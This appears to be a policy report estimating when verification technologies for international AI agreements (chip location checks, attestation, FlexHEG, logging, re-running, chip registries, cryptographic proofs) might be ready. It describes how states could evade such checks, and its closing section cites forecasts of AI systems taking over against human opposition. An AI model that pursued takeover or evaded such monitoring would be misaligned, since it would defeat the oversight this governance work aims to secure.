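No state has yet relied on any of the six technologies to check another state, which sets a rough upper limit on how likely such use has been. The six have gone a combined 67 years without it, counting from routine use for the five technologies and from the 2009 prototype for the warhead equipment. If the yearly chance for each had been above 4.4%, or 36% per decade, the probability of seeing no use in that time would have been below 1 in 20. Counting from the first constructions, and from 1996 for the warhead equipment, gives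 216 years and an upper limit of 13% per decade. Both limits assume that the chance stays the same every year and that the six cases are independent. The cases are not fully independent, because all six technologies lacked a treaty that required them. No state has yet signed such a treaty, so how much one would raise the chance is unknown.

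## What shortens and lengthens the lag

In the five histories, having a buyer who needed the technology shortened the lag most. Slow standards, the time cryptographers needed to test a method by attacking it, and the replacement of old hardware lengthened it. AI is now speeding up research and coding more than those slower stages, and it has started to find weaknesses in cryptography that people have relied on for decades. The 20-year base rate is therefore probably too long for technologies held back mainly by missing research, but not for those held back mainly by distrust.

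### Buyers and funding

For *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products* (2024), Fischer, Trummová and colleagues interviewed 21 cryptography experts, each with at least ten years' experience, about why so much research never reaches products. From the interviews they derived a five-stage path: designing the method, standardising it, writing secure code libraries, building products, and getting people to use them. They call the path a hypothesis and did not measure how long each stage takes. They also favoured interviewees who had got cryptography adopted, so they probably heard less about methods that were never adopted.

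Of the factors that shorten the lag, a paying user has the best evidence behind it. Computer makers wanted anonymous attestation and put it into a standard almost as soon as its designers had finished. The blockchain market funded the race that cut the cost of proving an Ethereum block 45-fold in about a year. Encrypted email has lacked such demand. Two systems, PGP and S/MIME, have existed since the 1990s, but Fischer and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 years of email at a large university in which only 5.46% of users ever used either one and senders encrypted 0.06% of messages. One interviewee explained that people would rather have easy backups and searchable mail. WhatsApp avoided this problem by switching encryption on for everyone, and a regulator could do something similar for AI by requiring proofs before a model can be sold.

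However, demand can't make up for missing theory. In 2005 nobody knew how to build fully homomorphic encryption, so a cloud customer couldn't have bought it at any price.

Directed funding has a mixed record. Teams met the Ethereum Foundation's speed target within five months, whereas DARPA's DPRIVE programme took six years to produce a demonstration chip. Both funders set numerical targets, but the Ethereum teams were improving working software and needed about a hundredfold gain, while DARPA's teams needed new chips and a 100,000-fold gain. Ordinary research grants do less for deployment, because funders mostly count papers at leading conferences. An interviewee in Fischer and colleagues' study said that "practical impact does not get you papers at CRYPTO", one of the field's main conferences.

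### Standards, code and patents

A standard can speed up adoption by giving every manufacturer the same design to build, but agreeing on one is slow. One interviewee told Fischer and colleagues that academics get little credit for spending three years flying to meetings of the IETF, which sets internet standards. Another had worked on a widely adopted protocol whose designers found the standards process so painful that they left before it was finished.

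Some participants also want a weaker standard. Late in the drafting of TLS 1.3, which protects web connections, a group representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial firms pushed to restore an older way of agreeing on keys. The older method would have let banks monitor their own traffic cheaply, but it would also have let anyone who later stole a server's key decrypt its past traffic. A standard for AI inspections would attract the same kind of lobbying, because the companies and states that help write it would also be inspected under it.

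Almost all the interviewees said that new cryptography needs code that other people can use. Academics often write code to show how fast a method is and leave out the safety checks that a product needs. One expert spent a weekend trying to install Project Everest, a collection of formally verified security software, without success. The five histories don't show how many years the lack of usable code adds. Fairplay made general multi-party computation available four years before the sugar beet auction, for example, but the auction's designers wrote their own system.

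Patents don't clearly explain any of the five lags, although they have affected other cryptography. Claus Schnorr's patent on a simple signature method ran until 2008. Bitcoin, launched a year later, used a more awkward alternative and added Schnorr's method only in 2021. In 2022 NIST chose Kyber, now the main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, but still had to settle licences with patent holders. It warned that it might pick another scheme if the licences weren't settled by the end of the year. They were, so patents delayed that project by months at most.

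### Years of attack, and years of old chips

Waiting for cryptographers to attack a new method has prevented serious mistakes. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, grew out of a 2011 proposal and was still in NIST's competition in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to break it in about an hour on one processor core. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken the smallest version of Rainbow, a 2005 signature scheme and NIST finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. Anyone who had adopted either method after ten years without a serious attack would have had to replace it.

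Hardware lengthens the lag because chips take years to design, as AMD and Intel found with SEV-SNP and Heracles, and old chips stay in use long after better ones appear. Security developer Matthew Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that most trusted platform modules more than a couple of years old support only two kinds of key, RSA-2048 and the elliptic curve P-256. Software makers can send out a new method overnight but can't add it to a chip that has no room for it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The same could happen to monitoring devices installed under an AI agreement.

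### Post-quantum cryptography as a test of urgency

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA, and his method also works against elliptic-curve cryptography. Governments and companies have known for decades that they would need replacements, so developing them is a good test of how far urgency can shorten the lag.

Most of the replacements rest on lattice problems. In 2005 Oded Regev published one called learning with errors, and an encryption scheme based on it. The task is to recover secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. If the secrets are x = 3 and y = 5, the correct total for 2x + 4y is 26, but the published equation might give 27. Two exact equations would reveal both secrets. With hundreds of secrets, small random errors and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, nobody knows a practical way to find them, even with a quantum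 computer.

NIST asked for candidate schemes in 2016. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reports that NIST had picked four by July 2022. CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026) dates the first three finished standards to August 2024. They are ML-KEM, based on Kyber, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

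| Stage | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Regev's paper, 2005 | NIST's call, 2016 | 11 |
| Competition and standards | NIST's call, 2016 | First standards, 2024 | 8 |
| Rollout | First standards, 2024 | US federal deadline, 2030 | 6, if agencies meet it |

The research stage would be much longer if it were counted from Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme, which still has no practical quantum attack but needs very large keys.

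Post-quantum key agreement has spread quickly on the web. In October 2025, 14 months after the post-quantum standards were published, Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* reported that most human-initiated traffic on its network used it. A few companies supply most browsers and much of the server software, and they can update it automatically. They had also started before the standards were final, which was safe because they combined the new method with an old one and an attacker has to break both.

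Post-quantum signatures are taking longer to deploy. Filippo Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that those for certificates, which prove that a website is genuine, are far less widely available. A website gains little from a new signature while browsers still accept the old kind, because an attacker can forge the old one instead.

The deadlines have moved closer. In 2022 the NSA aimed to finish moving national security systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), an executive order in June 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google is aiming for 2029. In December the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI brought their own target forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) also told organisations to move faster, starting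 with high-risk systems.

Urgency has cut the planned federal rollout from 11 years after the standards to six, although agencies have yet to meet the new date. Privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed change will cost more and could take important systems down. The same urgency in 2015 could not have sped up the rollout this much, because no one had yet chosen what to install. For AI, a sudden political demand could quickly get attestation switched on in chips that data centres already own, but it would do much less to speed up proof of training, which is still at the research stage.

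### How much AI can shorten the lag

The best evidence that AI speeds up research comes from METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

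A lack of efficient algorithms delayed homomorphic encryption and succinct proofs for years. AI can now help find such algorithms, and it has already solved similar problems. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n²·²⁵ operations. The same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that AI had generated its main ideas. AI-written proofs have also cut some software verification from years to weeks.

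Google DeepMind's experience suggests a smaller effect. In October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the company's account isn't settled. Neither METR nor Google measured progress in cryptography or chip design. Much of the work on proof systems should suit AI well, because a computer can measure the overhead and check many of the security arguments.

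Even a large speed-up in research has a limited effect on the whole lag. If each stage takes Tᵢ years and AI makes it sᵢ times faster, then:

total lag = T₁/s₁ + T₂/s₂ + T₃/s₃

The post-quantum dates give an idea of the result, with speed-ups chosen for illustration:

| Assumption | Research | Standards | Rollout | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual and planned dates | 11 | 8 | 6 | 25 |
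| Research ten times faster | 1.1 | 8 | 6 | 15.1 |
| Standards also twice as fast | 1.1 | 4 | 6 | 11.1 |
| Rollout also twice as fast | 1.1 | 4 | 3 | 8.1 |

Even if research took no time, 14 years would remain. Cutting the 20-year median time to first real use by the same proportions gives about 12, 9 and 6 years. These figures could understate AI's effect, because first real use often comes before standards and wide rollout, so research makes up a larger share of that time.

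AI can speed up the writing of proofs and code and the search for flaws. That would remove the complaint about unusable research code, and it might ease the shortage of people who understand both cryptographic theory and engineering, which Fischer and colleagues describe. Chips are harder to speed up because, even if AI helps design one, a factory still has to make it and technicians still have to install it in thousands of servers. AI can also draft a standard quickly, but banks and security experts would still have to agree on what it should require. Faster research also would not have settled who could be trusted to supply the warhead-checking box that the United States, Russia and the IAEA were planning.

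### AI also finds weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a bug in the code won't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

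Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda notes that the NSA's list of methods organisations should look for in their systems includes pairing-based cryptography and elliptic curves smaller than P-384, but not RSA. He infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett notes that the list could reflect which methods the NSA normally approves. But he also finds that Chrome is about to stop trusting P-256 for keys that can vouch for any website, while still accepting RSA-2048 for this purpose. Soghoian reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts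 who see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because cryptographers call a method broken when any attack beats its claimed security. The best known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack taking 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break, but would still need 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. One taking 2⁸⁰ steps would need two weeks. Nobody outside the small group with access knows which figure is closer to the truth.

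Anthropic's separate research on lattices is public. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. The equations in these lattices reuse the same numbers in a regular pattern, which keeps keys small but gives attackers something to exploit. The computation the attack needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than it does for earlier attacks, but at the sizes in use the new attack needs far more. In an invented example where the old attack takes 2 to the power 0.3n steps and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³, the old attack takes fewer steps at n = 1,024 (2³⁰⁷ against 2¹⁰⁰⁰), and the new one takes fewer at n = 16,384 (2²⁷⁴⁴ against 2⁴⁹¹⁵). CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten real systems.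 Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them.

The five technologies depend on these assumptions to different degrees:

| Technology | What its security rests on | Current concern |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs like Zcash's | Elliptic curves with pairings | On the NSA's list |
| Zero-knowledge proofs built only from hashes | Hash functions | None reported |
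| Homomorphic encryption | Mostly structured lattices | Impractical quantum attack on some versions |
| Multi-party computation with secret sharing | Nothing unproven for the shares, but encryption for the links | Depends on the encryption |
| Attestation | Signatures, using P-256 at Intel and P-384 for AMD's SEV-SNP | P-256 is on the NSA's list |
| Formal verification | Logic and the proof checker | None for the proofs themselves |

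For attestation, a weakness in P-256 may matter less to an inspector than it seems. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a trusted platform module costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. A state that owns the machine could already do this, so a more expensive mathematical attack would mainly help people who can't reach the hardware.

An attack that breaks secrecy can also do more harm than one that lets people forge proofs. Anyone who recorded encrypted model weights last year can decrypt them once an attack becomes practical, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. But if an inspector checked an honest proof last year, a new way to forge proofs doesn't make its conclusion false.

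An assumption's age is now weaker evidence that it is safe. Elliptic curves had 41 years of scrutiny, while the structured version of learning with errors dates from 2010. If Valsorda's inference is right, the older assumption has suffered the more practical damage. He finds the lattice results reassuring because the labs looked hard and found only a theoretical attack. But in Otto's account of the research, Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

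Protecting against such surprises adds overhead. CIRG recommends larger keys, combinations of schemes with different foundations, and systems whose parts are easy to replace. It also recommends standardising more kinds of scheme, even if they are less efficient. If these precautions doubled a proof system's overhead, and overhead halved every year, the wait given by the overhead formula would be a year longer. Replacing a method built into installed chips could take much longer.

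AI could eventually also shorten the years a cryptographic scheme must withstand attack before people trust it. A scheme that survived months of attempts by the strongest models might deserve as much trust as one that people had studied for a decade. But the search for weaknesses would have to be open, and it is becoming less so. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Both companies are also adding safeguards against such use. These limits make sense for protecting the public, but for a rival state they mean that American companies and the US government know about weaknesses it doesn't, possibly in the signatures it would have to trust under an agreement.

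## What AI governance proposals need, and when their authors expect it

Proposals for AI agreements mostly depend on checking four things: where AI chips are, what they are computing, whether a deployed model is the one that testers examined, and whether anyone is hiding a data centre. Commercial technology can already check a chip's rough location, and attestation can show which model is answering if the verifier trusts the chip maker. Methods for rival states to check each other's whole training runs still need research. The best-known estimate for the hardware part of that research is 18 months to four years, not counting the time new chips take to replace old ones.

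| Claim | Main mechanisms | What they rest on | Who might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are where their owners declared | Timing signals to and from the chip | The chip's signing key and a network of trusted servers | Smugglers, and states that buy from them |
| Known chips are not running a forbidden training job | Attested logs, re-running, network taps, FlexHEG | Secure hardware, and a data centre that both sides trust | The company or state that owns the chips |
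| The deployed model matches the tested one | Fingerprints of the weights, backed by attestation, proof or re-running | Trusted execution environments or zero-knowledge proofs | The developer, possibly with its government's help |
| No large hidden computing exists | Chip registries, inspections, power monitoring, informants | Mostly records and people | States |

States are the hardest attackers to withstand. Ansari argues that a state could open up individual chips in a laboratory but could not afford to open thousands. This is plausible for attacks that rewire a chip with an ion beam, but less so for stealing attestation keys, because a state could repeat the cheap memory attacks described earlier on every server it owns. A mechanism for verification between rival states is therefore more useful the less it depends on attestation from the inspected chips.

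### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
3. The server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 2 milliseconds came from at most 200 kilometres away.
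4. Servers in other places do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore. If it were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, a message from a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds to get there and back by fibre, so a reply after 2 milliseconds rules Shanghai out. The owner can only add delay, which would make the chip seem further away. Radio links are about one and a half times as fast as fibre, so a cautious estimate from a 2-millisecond reply would place the chip within 300 kilometres of the server.

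Internet cables rarely run straight, and every router adds delay, so in practice the circles are wide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but not from one in the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The check also can't show who is using the chip, and a company in a forbidden country may rent it over the internet.

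A smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer location checks in the chip's place. Running the checks would cost under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers, according to a study by Brass and Aarne that Ansari cites.

Nvidia introduced its own version, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as combining data from the servers with signal delay. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, so that they can prove the chips' location to US export auditors. It gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as are used in the single large training run costed in the section on zero-knowledge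 proofs. According to Voltgrid News, only the two newest generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips support the attestation the software relies on.

Of these technical mechanisms, Fleet Intelligence has come closest to first real use. It arrived quickly because the hard part, a chip with its own signing key, was already being sold for other reasons.

### Metering, logs and re-running

Cloud companies' existing records can give an initial indication of what known chips are doing. Ansari reports that software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, the software produces many false alarms when training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it flags 9 or 10 of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically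 tested how well it works when the owner disguises the job.

Many proposed rules limit the size of a training run, so a verifier would also want each chip to have a meter that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. James Petrie has proposed scattering 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight limit if each block must also resist attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

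A meter shows how much a chip computed but not what. Ansari describes a design by Yonadav Shavit that adds this with logs:

1. During training, software built into the chips regularly takes a fingerprint of the model's weights and stores it or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps the matching weights, along with the training data and code.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their logs.
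4. The developer has to produce weights that match the logged fingerprints, and a record of how training led from one set to the next.
5. A data centre that both sides trust re-runs part of the training and checks that it arrives at the recorded weights.

Inspectors could catch a large run by checking a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run uses 10,000 of a million chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For a run on 1,000 chips, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. But a state that can install its own software on the chips can also falsify their logs.

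Re-running one step in 10,000 adds 0.01% to the computation, compared with the 10% calculated earlier for checking the same steps with zero-knowledge proofs. But the developer has to let its weights and data into a building that the other side helps to guard. Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the things still to be built.

Re-running also checks only the work that the developer declares. Baker and colleagues propose looking for undeclared work on the same chips by comparing the declared total with what the data centre could have done, as estimated from sensors such as power meters. For example, 10,000 chips that can each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could carry out about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at full power. If the declared jobs add up to only 7 × 10²⁴, the owner has to explain the remaining 3 × 10²⁴ or so.

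The weak point is the estimate of how much computation the chips could have done, because real programs never use a chip fully. If the verifier's estimate is uncertain by 10%, an owner could hide 10²⁴ operations, more than the 5.8 × 10²³ used to train BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022. An owner could also disguise forbidden work inside a declared program, and re-running that program would reproduce the declared result exactly. Baker and colleagues consider both problems unsolved.

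### Network taps and FlexHEG

A network tap is a device that records the data passing through a cable between AI chips. Large models are trained on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The trusted data centre can re-run a small part of the declared job, work out what should have crossed a particular cable during that part, and compare it with the tap's record. A forbidden job would normally produce different traffic.

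The verifier doesn't have to trust the chips to use these taps, and Baker and colleagues note that some versions could be added to existing chips, which is a big advantage over anything built into new hardware. But at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, 100,000 chips send 5 petabytes every second, so the taps could keep only fingerprints or random samples of the data. No one has yet shown how to confirm from such records that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

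Taps also miss work that needs little communication. A small job can fit inside one server, so its data never crosses the tapped cables. Training methods that exchange data less often make this worse. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts the watching device right beside the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed it as an addition to AI chips that could support international agreements. The design has a second, secure processor, called the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip:

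1. Every instruction and piece of data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor counts the chip's operations, fingerprints the data, and encrypts what leaves the enclosure.
3. It issues signed records, which a verifier can combine across thousands of chips without counting the same work twice.
4. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and can blow tiny fuses that disable the chip for good.

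"Flexible" means the parties can change the rules with new software instead of new chips. The design could also prove that a chip did not run a forbidden job. If the records account for every operation the chip could have carried out in a month, and all of those operations went to permitted jobs, the chip had no time for a forbidden one.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see the biggest advantages of these guarantees in international governance, where neither side would accept the other's word. However, the design places a lot of trust in one component, the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues recommend making its design open so that everyone can inspect it, but each side would still need to confirm that the factory built the processor as designed. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed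 ways to detect tampering during chip design and production and found that none gives enough protection alone.

It is also unclear whether the guarantee processor could work fast enough. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and the processor would have to check and encrypt all of it without slowing the chip much. The political problems may be harder to solve. Petrie and colleagues concluded that their original idea, a chip that automatically determines whether its owner is complying, probably won't work, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. They suggest requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve the licences that keep chips running.

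### Matching the deployed model to the tested one

A safety test is of little use if the company then deploys a different model. Any change to a model's weights changes their fingerprint, so the tester can record the fingerprint during the test and compare it with that of the model the public uses. This catches changes that a limit on computing would miss. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, even though it usually takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training.

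The hard part is proving which weights produced a given reply. Attestation can do this with little overhead, and FlashProve can do it with more overhead but without trusting the chip maker. A third option is to save a random sample of replies and re-run them with the tested weights in a trusted data centre. The inspector can send questions through an ordinary customer account, so the company can't tell which replies will be checked.

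This claim is easier to verify than a training run because each reply is short and the inspector can check a few at a time. A company could still run an untested copy for its own staff or for its government. Finding that copy means accounting for all the other chips.

### Finding hidden data centres

Because the five technologies can check only declared computing, the best starting point is a registry that tracks each advanced chip from factory to scrapyard. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, so a small number of inspectors could record nearly everything they ship if the host countries take part.

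Small gaps in the registry would matter. If owners couldn't account for 2% of five million registered chips, those 100,000 chips would be enough for a very large training run. Owners would therefore have to hand in broken chips instead of reporting them as scrapped. The registry would also miss chips made before it began, or in a factory inspectors don't know about.

A hidden data centre still needs electricity and gives off heat. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, not counting the power used by the rest of the building. Satellites and electricity records can help find sites of that size, but they can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation. Ansari found no study of how often such methods raise false alarms.

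Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: on-chip security features, network taps, sensors combined with re-running, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. The last three, which rely on people, need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, one violation in eight would escape all three. The real figure could be much higher, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

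### How long the authors expect it to take

The most quoted estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed putting a hardened security module on every advanced AI chip to stop the chip from running without approved software and, where required, a current licence. Chips at the time already had parts of this. The main gap was protection against tampering, and CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could close it with 18 months to four years of serious technical effort.

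Later writers have applied more broadly the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for hardware security. Ansari attributes to CNAS a further four years for the chips to become widespread, which gives a total of five and a half to eight years. He applies this total once to on-chip metering, and once to a group that also includes proof of training and enforcement built into chips. The CNAS estimate doesn't cover proof of training, which also depends on unsolved problems in cryptography and software.

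| Source | What the estimate is for | Estimate | Covers installation? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2024) | Protecting AI chips against tampering | 18 months to 4 years | No | Judgement, starting from features chips already have |
| Petrie and colleagues (2024) | FlexHEG with strong physical security | "Several years" | No | Judgement |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Six layers of verification | No date, but technical layers probably beatable until research advances substantially | Lists it as work to be done | Literature and 18 expert interviews |
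| Ansari (2026) | Metering, proof of training and built-in enforcement | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more | Yes | Taken from the CNAS authors |

The 36-month estimate for zero-knowledge verification of training, discussed earlier, covers only a proof of concept. The estimates in the table are not fully independent, because Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and FlexHEG, and Ansari's figure comes from the CNAS authors. None of them is based on how long earlier security hardware took. AMD's redesign after the SEVered attack took almost three years, in the upper half of the CNAS range, so an 18-month schedule would be unusually fast.

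The CNAS estimate, published in January 2024, also counts from when chip makers begin the work. If they had started immediately, tamper-resistant chips would have been ready between mid-2025 and early 2028, but in 2025 Intel and AMD still excluded physical attacks from their threat models. If work begins in January 2027, the estimate gives a date between mid-2028 and early 2031, and Ansari's extra four years move that to between mid-2032 and early 2035.

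Four years is a reasonable guess for how long the chips take to spread. If the world's AI computing doubles every year and every new chip has the feature, the share without it halves each year and falls to about 6% after four years. With growth of 50% a year, 20% would still lack it. But if owners keep all the older chips running, the 6% is as much computing as the whole world had when the new chips went on sale. An agreement would have to cover those older chips another way, such as with network taps, or require owners to destroy them.

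Ansari's April 2026 ratings of 20 mechanisms show a similar gap. He rates physical inspections and export controls as deployable now, and software location checks as needing only engineering. Metering, proof of training, FlexHEG and built-in off-switches need further research. These are largely the mechanisms treaties need most, because a treaty can't assume that the owner of the chips will cooperate. Fleet Intelligence has since moved location checks closer to ordinary use, but Ansari's order otherwise still fits the evidence.

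### The Chip Security Act and what exists in late 2026

The United States could be the first country to legally require one of these mechanisms. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (May 2025) reported that eight House members from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to include location verification in AI chips before exporting them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, had told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

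The Semiconductor Industry Association disputed this publicly in March 2026, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that chip tracking was of course feasible. He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own location software supports his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also points to working prototypes on the H100.

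By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Scott's was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

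The bill sets slower deadlines than it first did. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original with the text that a House committee approved in March 2026:

| Requirement | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Government assessment of stronger checks | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
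| Stronger checks on exported chips | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the president signs the committee's version in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027. Stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030, if at all. These are political deadlines, so they don't show how long the engineering will take.

The basic check may not need new technology either. The Commerce Department could accept either signal timing or periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date could borrow chips or bring them back for the day. She also points out that the bill would allow, but not require, the department to record every exported chip's location and user. Such a record would be the beginning of the registry that a treaty needs, and it would be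 much harder to reconstruct later.

Mechanisms that check what a chip computes are much less advanced. In April 2026 Ansari described FlexHEG as still at an early design stage. It has some government backing, since Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned Aarne and Petrie's work and two of the original proposal's authors worked at the agency. Baker and colleagues call for more research funding, pilot programmes with AI companies, and contests in which experts try to defeat the designs. CNAS suggested getting chip makers to pay for much of the work by promising them easier access to export markets if they build in the security features. That would create the kind of paying demand that sped up earlier technologies, but only while foreign customers still wanted American chips.

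## Comparing arrival dates with deadlines

Attested safety tests could reach regulators within one to three years. Monitoring devices for existing data centres would probably take three and a half to nine years, and cryptographic proof of a training run for a leading-edge model at least seven. Some prominent forecasters see a serious risk of uncontrollable AI within one to three years. If they are right, an early agreement between rival states will depend mainly on inspectors, seals and switched-off data centres, and new technology will take over gradually.

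### How soon the deadlines fall

The shortest deadline comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and people who want to stop them can't. At the same event, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, is closer than expected (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

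In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives about a one in three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down, and puts the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. His three-year takeover estimate is near 50%, assuming AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). A steady 10% a year would give only 27% over three years, so the higher figure must reflect that assumption, an annual risk that rises, or both.

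Other forecasts allow more time. According to a podcast summary by Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, who has long studied AI timelines, expects AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s and progress to speed up after that. These forecasts are all personal judgements. Three deadlines cover most of the range: two years (the end of 2028), five years (the end of 2031) and ten years (the end of 2036). The ten-year deadline would apply if progress were slower than either forecaster expects, or if governments slowed it.

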